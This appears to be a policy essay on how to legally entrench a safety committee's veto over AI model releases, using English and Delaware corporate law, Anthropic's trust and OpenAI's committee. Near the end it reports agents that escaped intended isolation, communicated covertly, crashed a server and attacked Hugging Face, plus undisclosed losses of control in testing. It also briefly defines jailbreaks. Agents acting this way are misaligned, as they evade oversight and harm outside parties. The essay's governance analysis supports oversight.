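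The deadline should run from the day the committee has the full test results. Otherwise, S could use up the time by delivering them late. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. That seems a reasonable limit for S too, with one extension. P wants its model out in 14 days and will object, but it can shorten the wait by letting the committee see results during training.

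### Evidence and deadlock

A committee that sees only management's summary will find it hard to refuse anything. S's committee should therefore have the raw results, access to the model and its engineers, and money to hire its own testers. Anthropic's Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but that is weaker than a right to test the model. More testers mean more chances of a leak, so testers should work on S's systems and never receive the weights.

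The committee could also ask for a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. S then has to show that the model is safe, so the committee does not have to prove it dangerous. The method is still immature for AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on safety assurance in other fields to identify limitations in current alignment safety cases. The committee should be free to reject a safety case even if it has every required section.

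Ordinary joint venture agreements are a poor guide to handling a deadlocked vote. Most of the 50:50 agreements that the consultancy Ankura examined had only boilerplate terms for resolving disputes. Such terms often refer a dispute to the owners' senior executives, which in S would return the decision to P. Giving a casting vote to a chair whom P appoints would do the same. A tied vote should therefore count as refusal, and S can apply again with better evidence. If the disagreement is about a test result, an independent tester whom both sides chose in advance can repeat the test. The tester should decide only what the model can do, leaving the committee to decide whether S may release it.

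### Why a veto cannot buy safeguards

A veto gives its holder only negative control, a term that Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) uses when a shareholder can block a company's strategic decisions but cannot take them alone. For S's committee, this limit matters most when safeguards are expensive. For example, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

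The committee gains some influence over spending if it makes its consent conditional. For example, it might allow a release only while S monitors all use of the model and keeps enough staff to answer the alerts. S may still decline to pay for this, but then it may not release the model. If S cuts the monitoring later, the consent ends and S must withdraw the model. This works for a model on S's own servers. S cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so it would have to meet every condition before publishing.

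The committee cannot use conditions to influence safety research that no pending decision depends on. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. At S, such a commitment would require a separate promise to pay.

A veto over the whole budget would not compel spending either, and if an outside foundation held it, EU merger law could treat the foundation as controlling the company. A veto over the budget, business plan or senior managers can amount to control, as The Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains. Vetoes that only protect a minority's basic interests, such as a veto over changes to the company's constitution, normally do not, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). A short list of safety decisions is less likely to cause this problem, though a lawyer should check the list's entry on the safety lead.

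### A model clause for S

The clause below assumes that S has put it in a document that P cannot change alone. The schedule lists the computing limits and names the independent tester.

1. S must not do any of the following without the Committee's prior written consent:
   - (a) start or resume a training run above the limits in the schedule, counting related runs together;
   - (b) use a new model internally, except for safety tests in a secure environment;
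   - (c) give anyone outside S access to a model or a new version of it, widen that access, or weaken a safeguard;
   - (d) copy a model's weights to any system outside S's sole control, including P's systems;
   - (e) change the safety framework or the schedule;
   - (f) dismiss or replace the safety lead, or reduce the lead's pay or powers.
2. The Committee may consent only if S satisfies it that the act is safe enough. It may attach conditions, and consent ends if S breaches one.
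3. If tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold in the safety framework, the Committee may not consent to its release until an outside expert has reviewed S's safety case.
4. The Committee must decide, with written reasons, within 30 days of receiving the test results and access it has reasonably requested. It may extend this period once, by 30 days. Consent needs two votes, and silence is refusal.
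5. Any member may halt an activity under 1(a), (b) or (c) for 72 hours. The Committee may prolong the halt.
6. S may make a change without consent if the change only adds a safeguard or restricts access. S must tell the Committee within 24 hours and undo the change if the Committee so directs.
7. If S and the Committee dispute a test result, the independent tester repeats the test. S must not act in the meantime, and P takes no part in the decision.

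"Safe enough" is no more precise than "material", but S has to satisfy the committee, so the model stays where it is while they argue.

**A clear threshold breach.** Tests show that S's model can break into well-protected systems without human help. S would need consent for the release under paragraph 1(c) even without this result, but the result means that paragraph 3 also requires an outside review first. P will almost certainly miss its 14-day target. However, the refusal need not be permanent. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release, strengthened the safeguards and then judged them sufficient. S's committee could similarly give 50 vetted testers access on condition that S monitors everything they do.

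**A disputed test result.** S's engineers report that the model solves 30% of the tasks in a hacking test, below the framework's threshold of 50%. A tester working for the committee gives the model better tools and gets 60%. Such gaps are plausible, because Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. If the veto applied only above 50%, S's board would rely on S's own figure and release the model. The clause requires S to wait while the independent tester repeats the test. If the new result is 35% and rules out a breach, S no longer needs the outside review, but the committee may still refuse for other reasons. P could fairly complain that a false alarm had caused a delay of several weeks.

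**An urgent security patch.** S learns that users have found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a released model's safeguards. S retrains its filter and installs it that night. Paragraph 6 allows this without consent because the change only adds a safeguard, but S must tell the committee within 24 hours. The paragraph has no exemption for urgency, since P could call almost any launch urgent. If the product team adds a new coding feature to the patch, S needs consent for the feature.

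The clause is stricter if attackers are inside S's servers and the quickest protection is to move the weights to P's data centre, because paragraph 1(d) forbids that move without consent. S can instead switch the servers off until it reaches two committee members by phone. This may interrupt service for a few hours, but it doesn't leave P with a copy of the model.

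## Choosing the legal instrument that holds the veto

The model clause binds the parent company only if the parent cannot delete it; otherwise, the clause is advisory. Whether the parent can delete it depends on which legal instrument contains it. The subsidiary could use a board policy, its charter, a special share, a shareholder agreement, or a trust or foundation that holds shares.

A board policy is the easiest instrument to adopt and the weakest. S's board can create the committee and delegate the release decision to it at a single meeting, but a new board chosen by P can take the decision back just as quickly. The policy also gives nobody outside S a legally enforceable right. S should still use a policy for details that change often, such as test methods, but not for the veto.

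### English articles and the sole shareholder

English courts enforce vetoes in a company's articles. The articles of Quin & Axtens, a London department store, barred the board from buying or letting premises if either of two managing directors dissented. One of them, Salmon, dissented from such plans, but a shareholders' meeting approved them by a simple majority. In *Quin & Axtens v Salmon* (1909), the House of Lords upheld an injunction against the company, because the shareholders were in effect trying to change the articles without a special resolution.

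S's committee would be in a weaker position than Salmon, because P can pass a special resolution at any time. Salmon was also a shareholder, and under section 33 of the Companies Act 2006 the articles are a contract only between the company and its members. In *Eley v Positive Government Security Life Assurance* (1876), a solicitor could not enforce an article that promised him the company's legal work. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce many contracts made for their benefit, but excludes articles of association. Committee members who own no shares therefore can't enforce the veto themselves.

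Entrenching the model clause in S's articles would not stop P from removing it while P is the only shareholder. Section 22 lets a company make chosen articles harder to change than by special resolution, so S's articles could require the committee's written consent before anyone amends the clause. S would have to notify Companies House that its articles contain such a provision, so outsiders could find out about it. But under section 22(3), entrenchment does not prevent an amendment that all the members agree to. P is the only member, so it could still delete the clause on its own, however the articles are worded. S needs a second shareholder, independent of P, before a veto in its articles can bind P.

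### One share in independent hands

Suppose S issues a single special share to H, a holder independent of P. H becomes a member, so P can no longer remove an entrenched clause by itself, and H can enforce the articles as Salmon did. If the veto is one of the share's rights, English law also protects it as a class right. Under section 630, a company can vary the rights of a class of shares only as its articles allow or, if the articles set no procedure, with the consent of the holders of three quarters of that class. H holds the whole class, so P's votes don't count. The UK government took such a share in Rolls-Royce when it privatized the company in 1987, and Rolls-Royce needed the government's consent to change the articles that limited foreign shareholdings.

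If S's articles let a special resolution of all the shareholders vary class rights, P can pass that resolution, so the articles should require H's written consent instead. They should also forbid S to issue more special shares, because issuing three more to P would give it 75% of the class.

Courts read the protection narrowly as well. In *White v Bristol Aeroplane* (1953), a company proposed to issue new shares that would dilute its preference shareholders' voting power. The Court of Appeal held that the company did not need their consent, because the new shares would affect how much their rights were worth to them but not the rights themselves. S's articles should therefore list the changes that count as varying H's rights, including any change to the model clause, the committee or the size of the board.

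H may also need to protect the people who use the veto from dismissal. A company's articles cannot take away the shareholders' power to dismiss directors, but they can give some shareholders extra votes. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), a brother and two sisters each held 100 shares in a family company whose articles tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove him. The sisters cast 200 votes to remove their brother, he cast 300 against, and the House of Lords upheld the article. H's share could similarly carry 1,000 votes, against P's 100, on a resolution to remove a director who sits on the safety committee. Letting H appoint the committee would be simpler, and its members would not have to be directors.

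H should be independent of P. A law firm that P pays, or an employee of P, would be a second shareholder in name only. An individual may die or sell the share. A company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shares, can hold it indefinitely, provided that P has no say over its members or directors. S should also pay several years of H's costs in advance, since P could otherwise cut off H's funding by having S stop the payments.

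P has to agree to all this, because it controls whether S issues the share. It will probably agree only in exchange for something it wants, such as a regulator's approval or the purchase of S itself. A founder selling S should therefore insist on the special share before the sale closes.

### Promises about votes

A shareholder agreement is a private contract, and English law limits what the company can promise in one. In *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992), a company and its shareholders had agreed that it would create no new share capital without everyone's written consent. The House of Lords held that the company could not give up by contract its statutory power to increase its capital, but that the shareholders could validly promise one another how they would vote. By the same reasoning, S cannot validly promise never to amend its articles. But P can promise H that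 it will vote against an amendment, and a court can order a shareholder to vote as agreed, as in *Puddephatt v Leith* (1916).

P can make this promise by deed to anyone, including someone who owns no shares. But if P breaks the promise and signs the amendment before a court can act, the amendment normally takes effect, and H is left with a claim against P that may be worth little if P is abroad. If H holds a special share instead, an amendment made without H's consent is ineffective, and H can sue S at home.

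S can also promise H directly that it will not release a model without the committee's consent. *Russell* does not prevent this, because releasing models is ordinary business and not a statutory power over the company's constitution. A court could enforce the promise by injunction even if H owned no shares. P should sign the agreement too, because otherwise only S is bound. The agreement can then cover matters that fit badly in the articles, such as P's promise to fund the committee for five years. Unlike the articles, which bind every shareholder, the agreement would not bind someone who bought P's shares in S without signing it.

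### Delaware's charter and class votes

Delaware law lets a company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, give outsiders more power. Section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law allows the charter to give some of the board's powers to people who need not own stock. Section 102(d) allows the charter's provisions to depend on a decision by any person or body. So S's charter could forbid a release until a committee of non-stockholders approves it. But once P has replaced the board, it can amend the charter within days to remove this requirement.

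A special share also helps here because section 242(b)(2) gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights". In a 2024 decision about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court limited this vote to changes in rights specific to the class. If S's certificate gave the veto to the committee in one article and created H's share in another, P could argue that deleting the veto did not change H's share. The share's terms should therefore include both the veto and a right to vote on any change to the committee.

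Delaware law also gives more protection to directors elected by a special class of stock. Only that class can remove them without cause, so H would not need weighted votes to keep its directors in place. An outsider that cannot own stock could instead hold the company's debt, because section 221 lets the certificate of incorporation give votes to debt holders.

### The Moelis litigation

Many Delaware companies prefer to put vetoes in a contract, which they can change without filing an amendment with the state. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it agreed to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of action. A pension fund that held shares sued in 2023.

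In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the approval rights invalid under section 141(a) because they covered so much of the company's business that the board had become little more than an advisory body to the founder. As Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the court treated the provisions as void and had ruled that the fund's delay in suing was no defence to a claim that they were void.

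The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law. The section lets a corporation agree, by contract with current or prospective stockholders, not to take specified actions without the approval of named people or bodies. It did not apply to the pending lawsuit, so the appeal went ahead.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery. It held that the provisions were at most voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenged them, because the company could lawfully have put them in its certificate. Equitable defences therefore applied, and the fund had sued too late, nine years after the company disclosed the agreement. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the approval rights had broken section 141(a).

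S should therefore base a new veto on section 122(18), not on the founder's victory. Under that section, S could agree with H not to take any of the six reserved decisions without the committee's approval. The committee members need not own stock, but the other party to the contract must be a current or prospective stockholder. If P is the only other party, P can have S agree to cancel the contract. So in Delaware, too, H needs a share in S, or at least a genuine prospect of one. The contract also cannot contradict S's certificate or do anything the certificate could not lawfully do.

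Section 122(18) doesn't cover a contract with someone who will never own stock. Such a person would have to rely on an ordinary commercial agreement, for example one in which S promises a testing body not to release a model that fails its tests. A narrower promise is legally safer, because a contract that gave the tester a veto over most of S's business would look like the governance agreements that the Court of Chancery has struck down. After the Supreme Court's decision, it is unclear how a court would treat such a contract.

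### Trusts, foundations and Anthropic

A trust can solve the problem of who H should be, because trustees can hold the special share for a stated purpose and pass it on to their successors. But under the English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can end the trust and take the property. If P were the only beneficiary, it could demand the share. English courts also generally refuse to enforce a trust for a non-charitable purpose, so a company limited by guarantee is often safer. Delaware law permits non-charitable purpose trusts.

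A foundation could instead own most of S's voting shares, but it would then be the parent, and S's committee would have to be able to resist it. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the foundation behind Novo Nordisk and the trust behind Hershey have missions that fit well with investors' interests. These companies therefore offer little evidence of how a foundation would handle a costly safety dispute.

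Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known trust at an AI developer. Its main power is to appoint directors, not to veto releases. Anthropic's revised prospectus of November 2026 gives the Trust one Class T share, which elects and removes a majority of the board (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). That majority is four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The Trust does not set strategy or vote on ordinary shareholder matters (Libnanews, *Anthropic*), and it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

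If the four directors chosen by the Trust vote for a release that the trustees oppose, the trustees can replace them. But to stop the release, the trustees would have to learn of the decision, find candidates and hope that the new directors vote differently, all before the model is out. A veto holder would only have to refuse consent. A majority of directors can do things that a veto holder cannot, such as paying for more safeguards or replacing the chief executive. A developer that wants both powers needs a share that carries the right to appoint directors and the right to veto releases. The OpenAI Foundation appoints directors through Class N stock but gets its power to halt releases from other documents.

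The founders also hold power at Anthropic. Their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues, so they decide who fills the other three board seats. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. The Trust then keeps its appointment rights. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms.

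A supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust itself. The Trust's designers described this power as a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) and said the required supermajority would rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that such changes did not need the trustees' consent and that only the company and certain long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement.

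The flotation has made the rules more complicated. The Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, and changes to the overall structure need substantial agreement from several parties. Employees have Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the October draft of the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

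S should not copy Anthropic's failsafe. A supermajority at Anthropic requires many shareholders to agree, but P alone has a supermajority at S, so it could use the same provision to dismiss H whenever the two disagreed.

### Objections to a holder that P cannot dismiss

The obvious objection to H is that it answers to nobody. Fried and Reiter call such holders "agents without principals", and their main example is a wholly owned subsidiary. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an 11-seat board with nine seats for directors who chose their own colleagues and successors. A shareholders agreement and the charter let the board block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

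In July 2021 the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the licensee also sold ice cream in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling there permanently. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

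Their account deserves some caution because Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The cost to investors is also uncertain. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion in the months after the announcement. But in January 2022 investors also reacted badly to Unilever's failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the dispute is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

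The Ben & Jerry's case is a better argument against a vague mandate than against vetoes in general. The company's board had to protect a "social mission", which its members could read very broadly. S's committee can refuse only six kinds of decision, and none of them would let it start a boycott. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, recommends also tying the veto to a defined risk threshold, so that a court can see whether a model has crossed it. That would make H more accountable, but it would bring back the problem of thresholds that nobody can measure reliably. S's clause relies on written reasons instead, which is a substantial concession to the committee.

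Fried and Reiter see a similar failure at OpenAI, where most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats and many safety researchers later left. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Dismissing a chief executive is also a much more drastic step than refusing one release. These are only two cases, and critics more often say that such holders give way to commercial pressure too easily.

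Fried's own remedy is the failsafe, which he calls a kill switch. He told Gioino that guardians will back off if investors can remove them. This is plausible, but he and Reiter accept that the failsafe also makes the guardians less able to pursue their mission. S could give H's directors fixed terms and let an outside body, such as a university or a professional institute, remove them for misconduct. P could complain to that body but could not remove directors itself.

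Deadlock is a more practical worry. Fried expects that requiring a trust's agreement will "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. S's list is short and its committee has deadlines, so ordinary delays should be tolerable. It would be worse if H were dissolved or stopped responding, because nobody could then give the required consent. P could not count on a court to bypass H. In *Harman v BML Group* (1994), the Court of Appeal refused to order a shareholders' meeting that would have bypassed one shareholder's class right to be present. S's articles should therefore name a successor who takes over the share if H ceases to exist or fails to act for a set period.

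A veto also lowers what investors will pay for a company, at least if they expect its holder to use it. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. The Standard reported that Anthropic went public at an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which suggests that investors will accept a powerful trust. But Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust, so the valuation doesn't show what investors would pay for a company with a permanent veto. In S's case, P bears the cost through lost sales and a lower price if it ever sells S. Any effective veto has this cost, and S can only limit it by keeping the list short.

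Fried and Reiter also argue that competitors without guardians will take the opportunities that a company with guardians gives up. This is probably true of profitable products. A veto at S can keep S's model from causing harm, but only a law that covers S's competitors can stop them from releasing something similar.

### The instruments compared

S's best protection is a special share that contains the model clause in its terms and is held by a guarantee company or purpose trust that P doesn't control. An agreement signed by S and P should support the share, and a board policy can hold the technical details. The table assumes that P owns all the ordinary shares and that H is independent.

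| Instrument | Who decides? | Who can change the rule? | Who can remove or starve the decider? | Who can enforce it before release? | Does it bind P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board policy | Committee, while the board allows it | The board, which P can replace | The board | Nobody outside S | No |
| Charter provision, with P as sole shareholder | Committee | England: P alone. Delaware: P and a board it has chosen | P, through the board | England: only S or P. Delaware: an outsider's right to sue is doubtful | No |
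| Special share | H, or a committee that H appoints | Nobody without H's consent | Nobody within the group, if the terms protect H and S has paid its costs in advance | H, against S | Yes, if the terms are tight |
| Shareholder agreement | Committee named in the agreement | The parties together, including H | Depends on what S and P have promised | H, against whichever of S and P signed | Only if P signs and a court can act in time |
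| Trust or foundation holding shares | Trustees if their share carries a veto, otherwise the directors they appoint | Depends on the share's terms and the trust deed | Whoever can replace or fund the trustees | Trustees, as shareholders | Yes with a protected veto; an appointment right alone is not enough |

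## Placing the veto in the parent's own board: OpenAI's safety committee

S needs a special share held by outsiders because its parent wants the release. OpenAI's structure is designed for the opposite case, where the parent is the cautious one. The parent is the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware charity, and the subsidiary is OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt Group's releases. The difficulty is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on Group's board.

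### How a minority shareholder controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. Both attorneys general let the revised plan proceed in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return for Delaware's statement of no objection. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the nonprofit (the OpenAI Foundation) signed, contains a similar list.

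According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26% of Group. It controls Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that two thirds of the shareholders' votes can remove a director too, but that the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have to support the removal, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

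Class N stock also comes with six vetoes. Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create most other kinds of stock that can elect directors;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

S's special share would need much the same protection against amendment and dilution. But the list does not include releasing a model, so the power to halt a release has to come from somewhere else.

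The Foundation could sell its ordinary shares and still control the board, as Bracy points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. Giving it up would probably count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice to California.

### What the committee can stop

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment". It can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. Like S's committee, it can therefore rely on its own judgement. Its power to require mitigation also goes further than a veto. In principle the committee could order Group to pay for more monitoring, whereas S's committee could only make monitoring a condition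 of its consent.

The committee's power over what happens before a release is less clear. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and Group must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security, consistent with its practice before the restructuring. This could mean that Group needs approval to start a dangerous training run or test, or only that the committee reviews finished models. The Foundation's board defined the committee's authority in a written consent in September 2024. That document would help settle the question, but two years later Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish it. Bracy, a member of the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI, objects that Group's charter leaves "safety and security decisions" undefined. This gap is serious because a committee that has to argue about its jurisdiction may be too late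 to stop something dangerous.

On safety and security issues, the charter does require Group's own directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests. A Group director who voted to defy the committee because a delay would cost revenue would therefore breach the charter.

But directors may sincerely believe that a quick release serves the mission, for example because it brings useful technology to the public sooner or pays for safety research. A Delaware court would probably defer to that belief if it was honest and informed. The duty rules out only one reason for releasing a model. It also does not cover matters such as lobbying, a limit that Not For Private Gain criticizes.

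### Charter, contract and promises to two states

OpenAI's protections are in several documents, and the right to enforce each protection depends on which document it is in. The committee's power to halt a release is in the weaker documents.

| Protection | Where it stands | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes Group's directors | Group's charter | Group, with the Foundation's consent | Foundation |
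| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Group's charter | Group, with the Foundation's consent | Foundation; other stockholders in theory |
| Committee approves Group's safety and security actions | Contract between the Foundation and Group | The two parties together | Foundation |
| Committee exists, with power to halt releases | Foundation's internal documents and its promises to the two states | Foundation's board, after notice to California | Attorneys general |
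| Group supplies staff and technology to the Foundation | Contract between the Foundation and Group | The two parties together | Foundation |

The charter provisions are the most secure. Before the Foundation agrees to change the mission or weaken its Class N rights, it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. If Group's directors ignore the mission, the Foundation can replace them without going to court. Other stockholders could try to sue on Group's behalf, but they would be asking a judge to make the directors disregard the stockholders' own profits.

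The approval right is only contractual, although it matters most when a release is days away. Section 122(18) of Delaware's General Corporation Law supports a contract of this kind because the Foundation is a stockholder. The committee is not a legal person, so the Foundation would normally have to bring any claim to enforce it. The Foundation and Group can also amend the contract. They must promptly send California any material amendment, but the memorandum gives California no right to refuse it. In its September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, not even whether it was still in place.

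California and the Foundation are the only parties to the memorandum. Neither can end it without the other's consent, and the Foundation has accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum specifies no remedy, so the judge would have to decide whether to order the Foundation to keep its promise or impose a milder remedy. Group did not sign the memorandum, which makes it harder to sue Group directly for breaching it.

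Delaware's attorney general also has authority because she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. Her office says that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that either state could intervene if the committee let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. This is probably right in principle, but a judge would be reluctant to overrule the committee's technical assessment without strong evidence that money had influenced it.

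### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on Group's board. If his committee refused a release worth billions of dollars, the Foundation's board could narrow the committee's powers or change its members, and almost everyone voting would also be a director of the company that wanted the release.

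The memorandum provides that the committee "will continue to have" its authority to halt releases, so abolishing that authority would look like a breach. Yet the same paragraph requires the Foundation to give notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies that the Foundation may make them, and sets no minimum notice period. Replacing the members is easier still. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but doesn't specify how long he must stay. A new chair would have to be a Foundation director who is not on Group's board, which at least rules out Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Group's other directors.

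Directors who sit on both boards owe different duties in each role. They must attend annual training on the difference, given by Group's own compliance officer and outside counsel. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. Training is a weak remedy for a conflict of interest, and it would be more effective to restrict votes on changes to the committee to directors who sit only on the Foundation's board.

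The two states required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, but to both boards, so neither met this requirement. Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He appears to be the second Foundation-only director, about seven weeks ahead of the deadline. California's memorandum calls for a "current" director, which on a narrow reading might mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version has no such wording, and a newcomer is likely to be more independent.

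Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. It is encouraging that OpenAI gave a seat to someone who says this. He will probably make the committee better at judging evidence, but he and Kolter cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

The committee also needs staff. Under the memorandum, Group must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the people and technology it reasonably requires. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A similar clause would help S's committee. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing Group, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Group is the part that "ensures safety"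 and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a parent whose committee can stop the subsidiary's products, but he was answering a question about safety research staff, so the remark doesn't prove that the committee is idle.

The Foundation has a financial reason to dislike delays. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will also receive more shares if Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents these extra shares as a way to link the Foundation's resources to the company's success, while *Not For Private Gain* warns that they will bias the committee towards speed. The 26% stake alone would create much of the same bias. But committee members don't own the Foundation's shares, so they face less pressure than investors do.

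### Two delays and a missed warning

The best evidence that the committee has an effect is Kolter's testimony in the same lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data before the final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back.

A committee with no real influence would have less to report than this. It is unclear from the testimony which models were involved, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee. The committee's legal power is also untested, because agreeing to a request doesn't show how a company would respond to an order, and an advisory committee with a respected chair could have the same record.

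The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 tested what the committee knew more than its power to refuse. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

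Not For Private Gain points out that it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to restart the evaluations. It would have needed approval if the approval right is read broadly, but not if the committee reviews only finished models.

The rules on information may explain part of the problem. Kolter can attend Group's board meetings and receives whatever Group's directors receive about safety. If managers don't tell the directors about a warning, he has no automatic right to hear about it either. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (both figures from Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A better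 rule would require staff to report every such incident directly to the committee within a day or so.

OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation. The company has since tightened its procedures considerably. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the post is vague about the committee's role, stating that decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. If the committee has a right to approve these decisions, the natural wording would be "must be".

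The committee also depends on employees who are willing to speak to it. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it agreed with their recommendations about working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An outsider can't tell who is right about the reasons for the dismissals. Colleagues could be afraid to speak even if OpenAI's explanation is true, and the committee should ask them in private.

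Outside testers could make the committee less dependent on employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR, which had already examined the Hugging Face incident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The committee would benefit most if the testers could send it their findings without first clearing them with management.

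### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a staff revolt reversed Altman's dismissal within days, which is another reason not to rely on legal powers alone. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the whole enterprise, and four of its six directors had voted to dismiss him, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. No investor could remove the directors, because the board chose its own members, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had no seat.

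Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. Because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, the staff could plausibly have continued their work at Microsoft. If they had left, the directors would have kept lawful control of a company with few employees and an uncertain future. The directors gave way, although no court had overturned their decision and nobody had shown that it was invalid.

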